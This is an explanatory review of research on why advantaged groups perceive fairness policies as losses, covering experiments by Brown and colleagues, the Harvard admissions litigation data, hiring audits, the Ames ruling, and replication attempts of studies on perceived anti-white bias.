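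### Rattlers and Eagles

The history and politics of white and Latino Americans may affect how people judge anything about mortgages. In study 7 Brown and colleagues avoided this by inventing two teams, the Rattlers and the Eagles. They told 496 Americans, about half of them white, that a personality test would decide their team, but put everyone in the Rattlers. In previous weeks the Rattlers had received 126 cash bonuses and the Eagles 79. The researchers explained that they recruited a fixed number of people each week, so more bonuses for the Rattlers meant better odds for each member.

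Participants then read one of two plans. The win-win plan added 50 bonuses for the Eagles and 5 for the Rattlers, bringing the Eagles to 129 and the Rattlers to 131. The lose-lose plan cut 50 from the Eagles and 5 from the Rattlers, leaving the Eagles with 29 and the Rattlers with 121. The researchers told participants, truthfully, that their votes would determine how many bonuses the teams received that week.

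On average, participants thought the win-win plan would hurt the Rattlers' chances (-1.00) and the lose-lose plan would improve them (+0.71), the opposite of what each plan would do. The gap between the two averages is the largest in the series.

Participants thought the win-win plan was worse for their team, but they were no less willing to vote for it. Of those who read the win-win plan, 46% voted for it, compared with 42% of those who read the lose-lose plan, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Average support on a 7-point scale was also nearly equal, at 3.70 for the win-win plan and 3.75 for the lose-lose plan.

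Each participant saw only one plan, so nobody chose between the win-win plan and the lose-lose one. News reports made the result sound more perverse than it was; CalMatters, for example, wrote that participants rejected the win-win plan in favour of the lose-lose one. It is still striking that more than half of those who read the win-win plan voted against extra money for their own team.

People who expected more harm from a plan supported it less. In the researchers' statistical model, the difference in perceived harm alone would have given the lose-lose plan about 0.64 points more support than the win-win plan. It actually led by 0.05 points, so something else must have favoured the win-win plan by roughly 0.6 points, perhaps sympathy for the Eagles or a dislike of cutting everyone's bonuses. The model can't establish that perceived harm caused the opposition, because participants who disliked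 a plan for another reason might have rated it as harmful afterwards.

The wording may have exaggerated the gap in perceptions. The researchers introduced the lose-lose plan as a procedure "to allocate more bonuses to whichever group previously received more bonuses". A hasty reader who knew that the Rattlers had received more would expect them to gain. The win-win plan offered 50 additional bonuses to the Eagles and "only 5 more" to the Rattlers, which makes the Rattlers' gain sound like unfair treatment. A chart beside the text showed the correct totals, but the opening sentences suggested the wrong answers.

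Study 8 tested whether seeing a harmless plan beside a harmful one would help people judge more carefully. The harmless plan gave the Eagles 50 more bonuses without changing the Rattlers' number, while the harmful plan took 50 from the Rattlers and left the Eagles' number the same. All 492 participants were again Rattlers. Some saw both plans, and the rest saw only the harmless one.

| Plan | Change for the Rattlers | Change for the Eagles | Average rating of the Rattlers' chances | Votes for the plan |
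|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win (study 7) | +5 | +50 | -1.00 | 46% |
| Lose-lose (study 7) | -5 | -50 | +0.71 | 42% |
| Harmless, shown alone (study 8) | 0 | +50 | -0.36 | 66% |
| Harmless, shown beside the harmful plan (study 8) | 0 | +50 | -0.19 | 87% |

Seeing the harmless plan beside the harmful one had no statistically clear effect on perceptions, which averaged -0.36 for the harmless plan alone and -0.19 when both were shown. Votes for the harmless plan rose from 66% to 87%, but the two groups answered different questions. Those who saw one plan voted yes or no, while those who saw both had to choose between them, and the alternative would have cost their own team 50 bonuses. The ratings of support are a better guide because both groups answered the same question. Support rose from 4.56 to 5.20 on the 7-point scale. Evidently, people can become more favourable to a policy even if their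 view of how it will affect their group does not change much.

Comparing the two studies raises a difficulty for the theory. The harmless plan shrinks the Rattlers' lead by 50 bonuses and the win-win plan by 45, so if people read a relative loss as an absolute one, the harmless plan should seem at least as damaging. But participants rated the win-win plan as much more damaging, even though only that plan gave the Rattlers anything. It also attracted fewer votes. The samples were different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the suspicion that the wording "only 5 more" affected the answers in study 7.

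### How disadvantaged groups judge the same policies

All the participants in these experiments came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, and in every experiment more than half were politically liberal. *Examining the Causes and Consequences of the Misperception*, Brown's (2023) doctoral dissertation, begins with a pilot study of 1,850 people from a nationally representative panel. They read a proposal to raise Black and Hispanic employees' wages until average wages were equal, without changing white employees' wages. White respondents rated the effect on white employees' earnings at -0.79, a larger perceived loss than for any of the harmless policies in studies 1 to 5, so the effect doesn't seem to result from using an online sample. Black and Hispanic respondents also expected white employees to lose, but by only -0.24 on average.

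Some of the loss that white respondents saw in this proposal may be real. Black employees earned 77% of what comparable white employees earned, and Hispanic employees 73%, so their pay would have to rise by about a third to close the gap. If white wages stayed unchanged until then, white employees could miss years of ordinary pay rises.

In a follow-up online experiment, Brown asked 597 people about six kinds of policy that gave more to a disadvantaged group and changed nothing for the advantaged one. White participants and men rated the effect on their own group at -0.57. Black and Latino participants and women rated the effect on the advantaged group at -0.15, which was not clearly different from zero. When asked for a percentage, advantaged participants estimated on average that the policies would reduce their group's chances by 24%, while the other participants' average estimate was almost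 exactly zero.

Two further results don't fit well with the explanation this pattern suggests, which is that advantaged people make an error that others avoid. Brown ran a mirror-image experiment in which the policies took resources from the advantaged group and left the disadvantaged group's resources unchanged. If people confuse relative and absolute changes, they should think the disadvantaged group gains. Advantaged participants (+0.25) and disadvantaged participants (+0.14) both leaned slightly that way, but the two groups did not differ reliably, although Brown had predicted they would. People seem less prone to imagine a gain when another group loses than to imagine a loss when another group gains.

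In another experiment, some of the 780 participants judged policies that affected two groups to which they did not belong. Black participants, for example, read about reducing gaps between Asian and Latino Americans. The difference between advantaged and disadvantaged participants was about the same as for policies that involved their own group, although Brown had expected it to be smaller. Participants as a whole also saw more harm to the better-off group in these policies (-0.45) than in policies that involved their own group (-0.21). Since people perceive losses for other groups too, protecting their own can't be the whole explanation. They may assume that one group can gain only if another loses.

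The dissertation is not an independent test because Jacoby-Senghor, a co-author of the 2022 paper, supervised it. As of late 2026, no other team appears to have published a replication.

### Mistake, distrust or argument

Brown and colleagues registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes it less likely that they picked out favourable results afterwards. Negative ratings are harder to interpret, because a participant can understand a description without believing it. Reason's *Privileged People Oppose Even 'Win-Win' Pro-Equality Policies, Says New Study* suggests that people who are used to hearing calls for redistribution may not have accepted the win-win proposals as sincere. The check in study 5 doesn't exclude this, because it tested whether participants could repeat the figures, not whether they believed them. The team experiments are more convincing on this point, since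 the researchers controlled the bonuses themselves and no bank or employer had to fund them.

Distrust of this kind can be rational. *The Political Economy of Zero-Sum Thinking* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2025) presents a mathematical model of elections in which voters have good reason to be wary of policies that others support. For example, suppose a policy will benefit two of three voters and harm the third, but nobody yet knows who will lose. Each has a two-in-three chance of gaining, so all three might favour it. If two then learn that they will gain and announce their support, the third can work out that she will lose. According to the summary of the model in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026), rational voters can reject a policy that was beneficial in expectation because they take other people's support as bad news for themselves.

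The model gives a reason why someone might be suspicious out of habit in an experiment. A white respondent who has seen real programmes cost more than their sponsors promised may expect the same of an imaginary one. The model doesn't make the participants' answers correct, though, because they were told the policy's effects and did not need to guess them from other people's votes.

Participants may also have accepted the stated effect but expected a loss elsewhere. For instance, more lending to one group might raise house prices for everybody. Study 1b made this less likely by asking about numbers of people instead of money, and the fixed bonuses in studies 7 and 8 left little room for such an expectation. In the experiment with unfamiliar groups, Brown asked directly how each policy would affect the better-off group's access to other resources, such as jobs or education. This was a good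 test of the explanation, but his written results for that experiment do not report the answers.

Some descriptions also made "no change" sound like a freeze. In the dissertation's salary scenario, technology firms would raise Black employees' total pay by $5.98 billion over the next five years and not change white employees' pay. Brown then asked how this would affect white employees' chances of a pay rise over the same period. On a literal reading, "harm" is a sensible answer. Participants saw more harm in the salary scenario than in some of the others, but the difference between advantaged and disadvantaged participants appeared in all six. A freeze also can't explain the result in study 1a's mortgage scenario, because white homebuyers' total stayed the same under the status quo too, yet participants rated the status quo as an improvement.

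People can also use their ratings to support a position. In his last experiment, Brown told some of the 892 participants that they were in a debate, arguing for either greater equality or the status quo, and would earn a 50-cent bonus for the strongest argument on their side. A control group gave their thoughts instead. All participants read policies that would give more to both groups, and he asked them to rate the effect on the advantaged group as accurately as possible. Advantaged participants' ratings averaged -0.28 in the control group, +0.09 when they argued for equality and -0.61 when they argued for the status quo. Disadvantaged participants' ratings shifted in the same direction, from +0.46 when they argued for equality to -0.09 when they argued for the status quo. If people were only misreading the figures, their ratings should not have depended on which side they had to defend.

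Even participants who expect a loss may not feel wronged by it. In the experiment with unfamiliar groups, Brown also asked how fair each policy was to the better-off group, from -3 (extremely unfair) to +3 (extremely fair). White participants averaged -0.12, close to neutral, although they had rated the policies' effect on that group at -0.52. Participants who saw more harm tended to see less fairness. The data from this experiment and the debate experiment are equally consistent with perceived losses making a policy seem unfair and with people looking for losses because they already think a policy is unfair.

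## When do fairness policies impose real losses on the advantaged group?

Fairness policies impose real losses on an advantaged group when the number of places is fixed and the policy changes who gets them. The clearest American evidence comes from selective universities, which until 2023 gave Black and Hispanic applicants a preference and so admitted fewer white and Asian American applicants. In the job market, however, employers still respond more often to white applicants than to Black applicants with equivalent qualifications.

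### Racial preferences at Harvard

In 2014, Students for Fair Admissions sued Harvard and the University of North Carolina (UNC) over their use of race in admissions. The lawsuits made public data that universities usually guard closely. Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom (2022), in *What the Students for Fair Admissions Cases Reveal about Racial Preferences*, used these data to estimate how large the racial preferences were. Arcidiacono had been the group's expert witness, and Kinsler had consulted for it.

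The Harvard data covered 142,728 American applicants over six years, excluding recruited athletes, the children of alumni and staff, and applicants with ties to donors, all of whom had much better odds of admission. Arcidiacono and his colleagues built a statistical model that predicted each decision from 319 variables, including grades, test scores, family background and most of the admissions officers' ratings. They then removed the effect of race from the model and used it to refill the same number of places.

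| Group | Share of places with preferences | Share without preferences | Change in places over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 36.1% | 42.6% | +491 |
| Asian American | 26.9% | 37.5% | +799 |
| Hispanic | 15.8% | 7.8% | -607 |
| Black | 15.5% | 4.3% | -839 |

By this estimate, Asian Americans lose more places to the preferences than white applicants do, although most polls and experiments on reverse discrimination cover only white people. The figures are probably an upper limit on the effect of a ban, because the model assumes that Harvard would change nothing else. Universities that can no longer use race tend to give more weight to other criteria that favour the applicants who benefited from racial preferences.

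Harvard's expert witness, the economist David Card, objected in *Rebuttal Report of David Card, Ph.D* (2018) that Arcidiacono's model omitted things that admissions officers consider, such as parents' occupations and a rating of each applicant's personal qualities. He also objected that the model pooled six years of applicants, even though applicants compete only against others in their own year.

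These objections mattered most for a separate accusation, that Harvard held Asian Americans to a higher standard than white applicants. Asian Americans received lower personal ratings than their other characteristics predicted, which Arcidiacono considered evidence of bias. They also received higher academic and extracurricular ratings than predicted, which he attributed to strengths missing from the data. Card argued that Arcidiacono needed a reason to attribute one gap to bias and the other to missing data.

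The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2019) found both models viable but relied mainly on Card's. The judge concluded that any penalty for Asian Americans was well under one percentage point and might not exist. Harvard admitted only about 5% of the Asian American applicants in Arcidiacono's data, so even a penalty of half a percentage point would reduce their chances by about a tenth.

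The two sides were much closer on the preferences for Black and Hispanic applicants. The judge found that if Harvard ignored race and changed nothing else, the Black share of students would fall from about 14% to 6% and the Hispanic share from 14% to 9%. Race was decisive for about 45% of admitted Black and Hispanic applicants. She ruled in Harvard's favour because she saw no workable alternative, and stressed that the applicants who benefited were highly qualified. But she accepted that the policy led Harvard to admit fewer white and Asian American students.

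The loss is larger when places are harder to get. UNC admitted almost half of in-state applicants but only 14% of out-of-state applicants. Arcidiacono and his colleagues estimate that without racial preferences, it would have admitted about 5% more white applicants from in state and 28% more from out of state.

In *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that college admissions are "zero-sum" because a benefit for some applicants comes at the expense of the rest. This is correct for a class with a fixed number of places, and it is equally true of preferences that mostly help white applicants. *The zero sum argument legacy preferences and the erosion of the distinction* describes how opponents of Harvard's preference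 for alumni's children quoted Roberts's sentence in a complaint to the Department of Education.

### Who gained places after the ruling

White students gained places at the most selective colleges after the ruling, but fewer than the Harvard model predicted. *The Students for Fair Admissions Fallout* (VerBruggen, 2026), a brief for the conservative Manhattan Institute, compared federal figures for students who started in autumn 2024 with those for earlier years. In the Ivy League, the white share of first-year students rose from about 35% to 37% and the Asian share from 30% to 32%. The Black share fell from 11% to 8% and the Hispanic share from 16% to 15%.

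A before-and-after comparison can mislead because these shares were already changing. The Asian share, for example, had been rising for years. *The Impact of the 2023 Students for Fair Admissions v Harvard Decision* (Snider, 2026) accounts for earlier trends and compares more selective colleges with less selective ones, where race had mattered less in admissions. Snider estimates that at highly selective private colleges, the ruling raised the white share by 2.0 percentage points and lowered the Black share by 1.8 points and the Hispanic share by 1.7. Asian gains were less consistent across her comparisons.

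The percentage-point changes for white and Black students are almost the same size, but the increase was about 4% of the white share, while the decrease was about 32% of the Black share. A preference for a small group can therefore greatly improve that group's chances while only slightly reducing the average chances of a much larger group's members.

Arcidiacono and his colleagues had predicted 18% more white admissions at Harvard, far above Snider's 4% for a wider set of colleges. Part of the difference may come from colleges changing their other criteria, and some may still use race. An analysis of law schools on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) estimates that preferences for Black applicants at the top four tiers of schools were still about half as large in 2024–25 as before the ruling. The share of students who don't state their race also rose by about two percentage points.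 If most of them are white or Asian, as one study found after California's earlier ban, the official figures understate those groups' gains.

The evidence is firmer on who lost places after the ruling than on who gained them. Bloomberg's *College Diversity Drops Again as Trump Ramps Up Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Black share was lower in autumn 2025 than in autumn 2023 at 25 of 27 elite colleges. The Associated Press' *Black enrollment is waning at many elite colleges after affirmative action ban* found mixed trends for white and Asian American students at 20 selective colleges. Results vary widely between colleges. For example, VerBruggen found that the Asian share fell from 29% to 24% at Yale but rose from 24% to 32% at Columbia.

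Affirmative action in college admissions mostly changes where people study. According to The Hechinger Report's *After affirmative action takeaways and puzzles from college admissions data*, more Black and Hispanic students enrolled at four-year universities in 2024 than in 2023, even as Black enrolment fell or stayed flat at nearly all of the most selective ones. The white applicants whom Harvard rejected under affirmative action presumably also went to college elsewhere. They lost a place at Harvard, which may be valuable, but few can have lost the chance of a degree.

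### Matched applications for the same job

Admissions figures cover a few dozen colleges that openly considered race. To find out how employers treat applicants in general, researchers run audits, sending out invented applications with equivalent qualifications under names that suggest different races or sexes. If employers reply more often to Emily than to Lakisha, qualifications can't explain the difference.

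*Meta-analysis of field experiments shows no change in racial discrimination in hiring over time* (Quillian et al., 2017) combined 24 American field experiments done since 1989. White applicants received on average 36% more callbacks than Black applicants and 24% more than Latino applicants. The gap between white and Black applicants did not narrow over the 25 years. If fairness policies had turned the job market against white applicants, that gap should have shrunk or reversed.

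The largest single audit, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), found a smaller gap. Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the biggest US companies and found that distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. The worst fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black applicants lost, so many employers treated Black and white applicants almost alike.

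On average, the companies replied to men and women at about the same rate, but some favoured men and others favoured women. A man who applied to a company that favoured women was at a real disadvantage because of his sex, even though men as a group were not.

Audits measure only an employer's first reply, mostly for jobs that require little experience. They mostly can't test promotions and senior appointments, where a company might try hardest to meet a diversity target. Some distinctively Black names may also suggest a poorer background, so part of the racial gap in replies may reflect class. The audits are strong evidence against a general preference for Black applicants in entry-level hiring, but they can't rule one out at a particular firm or for a particular post.

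### Have white losses matched Black gains?

*Questioning white losses and anti-white discrimination in the United States* (Earle and Hodson, 2020) tested the zero-sum belief against national data. If discrimination moves from one group to the other, white people should report more of it as Black people report less.

Earle and Hodson found no sign that improvements for Black people had come with a rise in discrimination against white people. In surveys from 2002 to 2018, the share of Black workers who reported racial discrimination at work fell, while the share of white workers who did so showed no clear change. FBI records from 1996 to 2017 show falling numbers of both Black and white victims of racial hate crimes. Earle and Hodson also used a study that asked the same people about everyday discrimination three times between the mid-1990s and 2014. Across these sources, white people consistently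 experienced less discrimination than Black people.

This is good evidence against the idea that every gain for Black Americans is a loss for white Americans, but much weaker evidence about the effects of particular policies. A workplace survey would not include the student whom Harvard rejected, and people who lose a job or a promotion to a preference often don't know it. Hate crime data measure violence and harassment, which fairness policies don't directly affect.

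Earle and Hodson also looked at beliefs, using surveys of about 5,900 Americans from 2012 and 2016. White respondents, including white Republicans, thought on average that Black people faced more discrimination than white people did. But white respondents and Republicans saw a smaller gap in discrimination between the races than the gap in people's reported experiences. Among white respondents, ratings of the two kinds of discrimination were almost uncorrelated (-0.02). Norton and Sommers had found a clear negative link, but they had asked people to rate discrimination for six decades in a row, which may have encouraged respondents to describe a trade-off.

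### Complaints by majority-group workers

Courts have long accepted that white people and men can be victims of discrimination, but some made it harder for them to prove. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, worked for Ohio's youth prison agency. The agency gave a lesbian colleague a promotion that Ames wanted, then demoted Ames and gave her old job to a gay man. An appeals court rejected her claim because she had not shown "background circumstances" suggesting that her employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. A worker from a minority group would not have had to show this.

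In its 2025 *Ames* ruling, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the requirement, imposed by some lower courts, that majority-group plaintiffs meet a higher evidentiary standard in job discrimination cases. The Court reasoned that Title VII gives every individual the same protection. It sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether the Ohio agency that employed Ames had discriminated against her. The ruling makes discrimination claims by majority-group members easier to pursue, but it does not show how often those claims are true.

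In December 2025, EEOC chair Andrea Lucas posted a video inviting white men who had experienced discrimination at work to contact the agency, and told them they might be able to recover money. An appeal like this is likely to increase complaints even if employers' behaviour stays the same, so a rise would be hard to interpret.

Older figures suggest that reverse discrimination cases were rare and seldom succeeded. In 1995 the law professor Alfred Blumrosen reviewed about 3,000 federal court opinions on employment discrimination for the Labor Department. Fewer than 100 involved reverse discrimination, and the courts upheld the claim in only six. But published opinions leave out settlements and people who never sued, and some claims may have failed because of the extra burden that *Ames* has since removed. The review is therefore weak evidence about how many white or male workers had a genuine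 grievance.

### One set of admissions files, several measures of loss

The Harvard data show how people can describe the same loss as tiny or enormous. In Arcidiacono's sample, Harvard rejected roughly 55,000 white applicants over six years. Without the preferences, it would have admitted about 490 more, less than 1% of those rejected. As in the interview example, nearly everyone rejected would have been rejected anyway, so a white applicant who blames the preferences for a rejection is very probably wrong.

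The preferences mattered more for applicants with a realistic chance of admission. Among those in the top tenth for grades and test scores, Harvard admitted 15% of white applicants, 13% of Asian Americans and 56% of Black applicants. Harvard also considered many other factors, so race may not explain the whole gap. Still, a strong white applicant who compares himself with a Black classmate with the same grades and scores sees a far larger difference than the 1% suggests.

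Lawyers disagreed over the same choice of measure. The universities argued that race affected few decisions, and UNC's expert calculated that it explained 1.2% of decisions on in-state applicants and 5.1% of decisions on out-of-state applicants. Roberts cited these percentages to argue the opposite. Applied to all the applications UNC considered over six years, they amount to about 6,100 decisions, or about 1,000 a year.

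People who doubt that white Americans face much discrimination usually cite national averages. Pincus (2025) reviews such evidence in *Reverse Discrimination* and finds no sign of massive discrimination against white people, but grants that scattered cases undoubtedly exist. People who sue start from one of those cases. Both sides can be right because the gains and losses fall on different people. A white student who lost a place at Harvard does not benefit when an employer in another state calls a different white applicant.

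An average is the right measure of which group has the harder time finding work, but it can't show whether a university treated one applicant worse because of race. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, as Roberts interprets it, applies to the second question. He wrote that the government must treat citizens as individuals and not as components of a racial group. On this view, a university can't justify treating an applicant worse because of race by pointing to the advantages that the applicant's group has elsewhere. The dissenting justices would have allowed universities to use race to remedy the effects of past discrimination by society, which means considering the position of the whole group.

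## Why would another group's gain feel like discrimination?

Another group's gain can feel like discrimination to people who think their own group is entitled to its advantage, who take pride in that advantage, or who assume that one group's gain always means a loss for someone else. Surveys support these explanations fairly well, since white Americans who see discrimination against white people tend to hold such beliefs. The experimental evidence is weaker. When researchers try to produce the feeling by changing what people read, the effects are often small, and larger studies have failed to reproduce two of the best-known results.

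### Rank and group pride

In 1958, the sociologist Herbert Blumer proposed *group position theory*, which holds that racial prejudice comes less from dislike of individuals than from a shared sense of where one's group ought to stand. Members of the dominant group feel that certain jobs, neighbourhoods and offices properly belong to them, and they fear that other groups want to take these away. They can therefore see a rival group's advance as theft even if nobody broke a rule. Lawrence Bobo later extended the theory to societies with several racial groups, and measured perceived competition between groups by asking people, for instance, whether more good jobs for one group mean fewer for another.

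The theory predicts that white Americans who learn that their position is slipping will defend it. In a 2014 study of 415 white Americans by the psychologists Maureen Craig and Jennifer Richeson, some participants read that white people would be a minority of the US population by 2042, while the rest read that Americans were moving around the country more. Those who read about white people becoming a minority gave more conservative answers on policy and rated other racial groups less warmly.

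McCarthy, in *Information about Whites Becoming the Demographic Minority Does Not Influence Political or Racial Conservatism*, repeated this experiment with 891 white respondents and the original wording. The article again increased agreement that a growing minority population would reduce white people's status, by 0.28 points on a 7-point scale. But it did not change respondents' views on policy or their ratings of other groups. McCarthy also reanalysed the 2014 data and found only a borderline effect on policy views (p = 0.054).

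A larger study had much the same result. In *Validating Whites' Reactions to the "Racial Shift"*, Engelhardt, Huffman and Oelerich (2025) gave 2,100 white Americans one of four articles. Three were about the shrinking white share of, respectively, the population, voters, and actors and audiences, and the fourth was unrelated. All three articles about decline made readers believe more strongly that white people were losing status as minorities gained it, a modest but clear effect of about 0.3 standard deviations. None changed readers' views on policy, and they barely affected the feeling that other groups were taking white people's jobs or threatening their values. However, the article about voters made readers slightly more willing to take political action such as supporting a candidate who had insulted immigrants.

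White Americans can evidently accept that their group is losing ground without feeling attacked. This counts against the idea that relative decline is enough to create a sense of injustice. It is less of a problem for Blumer's theory, which concerns a settled outlook rather than a reaction to one article. In an interview for *White Americans do not feel threatened by demographic change, new study finds* (Dolan, 2025), Engelhardt likewise suggested that people's sense of threat "seems baked in" after several elections in which demographic change was prominent. He also pointed out that the articles, unlike a politician, did not present the change as good or bad.

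According to *social identity theory*, which Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s, people draw some of their self-worth from the groups they belong to, so they want those groups to compare well with others. A relative loss can therefore hurt even if the group keeps everything it had. In his early experiments, Tajfel divided schoolboys into groups on a trivial basis. The boys often gave their own group less money than they could have in order to put it further ahead of the other group.

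People sometimes accept less for their own group to keep it ahead of another. Psychologists call this Vladimir's choice, after a folk tale about a peasant who is offered any wish, on condition that his neighbour gets twice as much, and asks to lose an eye. For example, a person might choose $8 for their own group and $4 for the other group over $10 for their own and $12 for the other. In *Vladimir's Choice and the Distribution of Social Resources*, Sidanius, Haley and colleagues (2007) gave white undergraduates a task of this kind. Students who identified strongly with their ethnic group were only slightly more willing to accept less for it to stay ahead, and the link disappeared once the researchers took other factors into account, which suggests that group pride was not the motive.

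Seeing ethnic groups as competitors did predict the choice, and so did *social dominance orientation*, a general preference for some groups to rank above others. Both attitudes fit Blumer's account better than Tajfel's.

On average, participants in the experiment by Brown and colleagues expected that cutting both teams' bonuses would help their own team. Votes for that plan resemble Vladimir's choice, but Vladimir knew what he was giving up. The votes may therefore reflect a mistake about who gains, while the other experiment may show a preference for being ahead.

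Threats to a group may also make its members identify with it more strongly. PsyPost's *Racial identity threats tend to generate more downstream consequences for white Democrats* describes an experiment in which white Americans who read about a threat to their group's power scored 3% higher on white identity. People with a stronger white identity were less supportive of policies that favour other groups and more supportive of preferences for alumni's children in college admissions. But a 3% increase is too small to explain much of the resistance to fairness policies.

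### Reading about racial progress

Wilkins and Kaiser offered a narrower explanation, in which only some members of the advantaged group feel threatened. They focused on *status-legitimizing beliefs*, the views that differences in status between groups are deserved and that the social order is just. Unlike people who already think the ranking of groups is unfair, people with these beliefs have reason to find a minority's rise disturbing, because it upsets a ranking they consider fair.

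Wilkins and Kaiser (2014), in *Racial Progress as Threat to the Status Hierarchy*, tested this in three studies of white Americans in 2012. In the first, with 71 people, those who saw more racial progress also saw more anti-white bias, but only if they held strong status-legitimizing beliefs. In the second, 160 people read either about racial progress, with examples such as Barack Obama and Condoleezza Rice, or about an underdog swimming team that won a national championship. Reading about racial progress increased perceptions of anti-white bias, again only among people who held these beliefs strongly.

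All 95 people in the third study read about racial progress. Some then wrote about a value that mattered to them, an exercise psychologists use to bolster self-worth. In that group, people with strong status-legitimizing beliefs no longer saw more anti-white bias. Wilkins and Kaiser took this as evidence that the original reaction came from feeling threatened.

A follow-up study by Wilkins and others suggested that the belief might protect people's self-worth. According to Wesleyan University's *Wilkins, Alumni Author New Paper on Threat of Racial Progress to Whites*, white participants who read about minorities' advances scored lower on a measure of implicit self-worth (automatic feelings about oneself). Their scores recovered after they blamed a setback on their race. Losing a job to bias is less painful than losing it to a better candidate. In The Conversation's *The dangerous belief that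 white people are under attack*, Wilkins concluded that some white people respond to social progress by seeing themselves as victims of discrimination.

In *Do Status-Legitimizing Beliefs Moderate Effects of Racial Progress* (2018), Crawford, Vodapalli and colleagues reported repeating the three original studies in 2017 with the same materials. They registered their plans in advance and analysed answers from 1,353 white participants in four samples. People with stronger status-legitimizing beliefs saw more anti-white bias in every sample, with correlations above 0.5, which is high for research on attitudes. People who believed that minorities had made more progress also saw more anti-white bias.

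This time, reading about progress did not make people see more anti-white bias, even if they held strong status-legitimizing beliefs. Nor did writing about a personal value change how much bias they saw. The article did strengthen the belief that Black Americans were better off than before, with average agreement of 5.47 on a 7-point scale, against 5.06 among those who read about the swimming team. In the first sample, which involved no article, the link between perceived progress and perceived bias was weaker among people with strong status-legitimizing beliefs, the opposite of what Wilkins and Kaiser had found.

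The original result may have been a false positive. An effect that depends on people's beliefs is hard to detect in samples as small as 71 or 95, and two of the three key p-values (0.05, 0.01 and 0.04) were close to the usual threshold. Crawford and colleagues calculated that if the true effects were as large as the ones in their own data, the original studies had at best about a one-in-five chance of detecting them. They also point to another study from the Obama years, which found that people with strong status-legitimizing beliefs saw more anti-white bias even without being reminded of racial progress. Wilkins and Kaiser did not find this among people who read about the swimming team, so that comparison group may have been unusual.

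Alternatively, the effect may have been real in 2012 and gone by 2017. Wilkins and Kaiser did their research under the first Black president, and Crawford and colleagues did theirs after Donald Trump's election, when stories of minority success may have seemed less threatening. Participants in one replication perceived less racial progress than those in the original study (5.02 against 5.41), but those in another perceived just as much. Crawford and colleagues also wrote a version of the article that stressed progress despite Trump's election, and the effect still did not appear. Crawford called both explanations plausible in *Study on racial progress and perceptions of anti-White bias fails to replicate* (Dolan, 2018).

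The entry *Racial Progress as Threat to the Status Hierarchy* in FORRT's replication database lists three failed replications, although one seems to be the Crawford project under another name. The original finding is more likely to have been a false positive than a real effect that later disappeared, because people still noticed the progress that was supposed to cause the effect.

The correlation that held up could arise without anyone feeling threatened. Someone who thinks the social order is already fair has little reason to accept preferences for minorities and may see any such preference as discrimination.

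### A company that values diversity

Dover, Major and Kaiser (2016) studied a milder trigger, a company's statement that it values diversity. According to UC Santa Barbara's *Tessa Dover Featured in the May Issue of INSIGHT into Diversity* (2018), white men took part in a simulated job interview with a fictional technology firm. Half received recruitment material describing the firm's commitment to diversity and inclusion, and half received material that did not mention it. The researchers monitored the men's cardiovascular responses and filmed the interviews for independent reviewers to rate. Men who had read the diversity message showed more physical stress. Fortune (2016) reported that they also expected more unfair treatment and more discrimination against white people.

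The prodiversity message did not reassure the people it was presumably meant for. *Cardiovascular, behavioral, and psychological responses to organizational prodiversity messages among racial/ethnic minorities* (Dover, Major and Kaiser, 2020) used a similar interview with 179 Latino men and found that the message did not affect their cardiovascular responses, their performance, or how fairly they expected the company to treat them.

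Later online studies repeated the part of the 2016 experiment about expectations, but not its physical measurements. Hachem and Dover asked people to imagine they were managers at a technology company and to assess job candidates. The first of their three studies had 872 white participants, according to the British Psychological Society. Participants then rated how much they agreed that the company discriminated against white employees, and that they would worry about their race putting them at a disadvantage there. *Supplementary Outcomes and Analyses*, which accompanies the research, gives white participants' average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

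| Study | Company discriminates against white employees: no message | With message | My race would be a disadvantage: no message | With message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.01 | 2.23 | 2.19 | 2.63 |
| 2 | 1.95 | 2.16 | 2.16 | 2.62 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 2.32 | 2.09 | 2.64 |

The diversity message raised both averages in every study, although the increase in perceived discrimination in study 2 could be due to chance (p = 0.063). The effect seems real, but it is small. Even with the message, the average white participant clearly disagreed that the company discriminated against white people.

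Some of this perception may be ordinary inference. A firm that advertises its commitment to diversity may be more likely to prefer minority applicants, and a white applicant can suspect this without feeling threatened. In study 3, Asian participants also thought the company with the diversity message was more likely to discriminate against white people (2.33 against 1.78), although they had no white status to defend, but Black and Latino participants did not.

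Inference is a less convincing explanation for the results in *Diversity Initiatives and White Americans' Perceptions of Racial Victimhood* (Kaiser, Dover et al., 2021). In seven experiments, white Americans read about companies with or without diversity awards, training or mission statements. If a company had such an initiative, participants thought the company valued white people less than Black people, and they were more likely to blame anti-white bias when a white man missed a promotion.

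The effect persisted when the white man was less qualified than the Black candidate. PsyPost's *Diversity initiatives heighten perceptions of anti-White bias* reports that it also persisted when participants saw figures showing that the company promoted white employees at least as often as minorities. Telling people that promotions were plentiful did not remove it either. As in the experiments on mortgages and bonuses, people seem to have perceived a disadvantage that the information they had did not support.

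Kaiser and colleagues found little evidence that the reaction depended on how strongly people identified with white people or supported the existing hierarchy. The finding about identification fits poorly with social identity theory, and the finding about hierarchy fits poorly with the 2014 explanation Kaiser co-authored, which implies that people who think the hierarchy is unjust should not feel threatened.

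### Losing to whom

If people care about their group's rank, it should matter whom they think they are losing to. Sumeyye Mine Iltekin Gocer and Joanne Miller tested this in *White Americans' "loser" perceptions and redistributive policy preferences* (Research and Politics). The study surveyed 727 white Americans in late 2019, according to Petrova's *Political loser perceptions alter white American views on wealth distribution* (2026). Half said whether white Americans had been winning or losing in politics lately. The other half answered a nearly identical question about winning or losing "compared to racial minorities".

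In the first half, people who thought white Americans were losing held much the same views on redistribution as everyone else. In the second half, those who thought white Americans were losing to minorities were less supportive of both general efforts to narrow the gap between rich and poor and spending to reduce income gaps between white people and minorities. The pattern remained after the researchers accounted for income, political ideology and racial attitudes.

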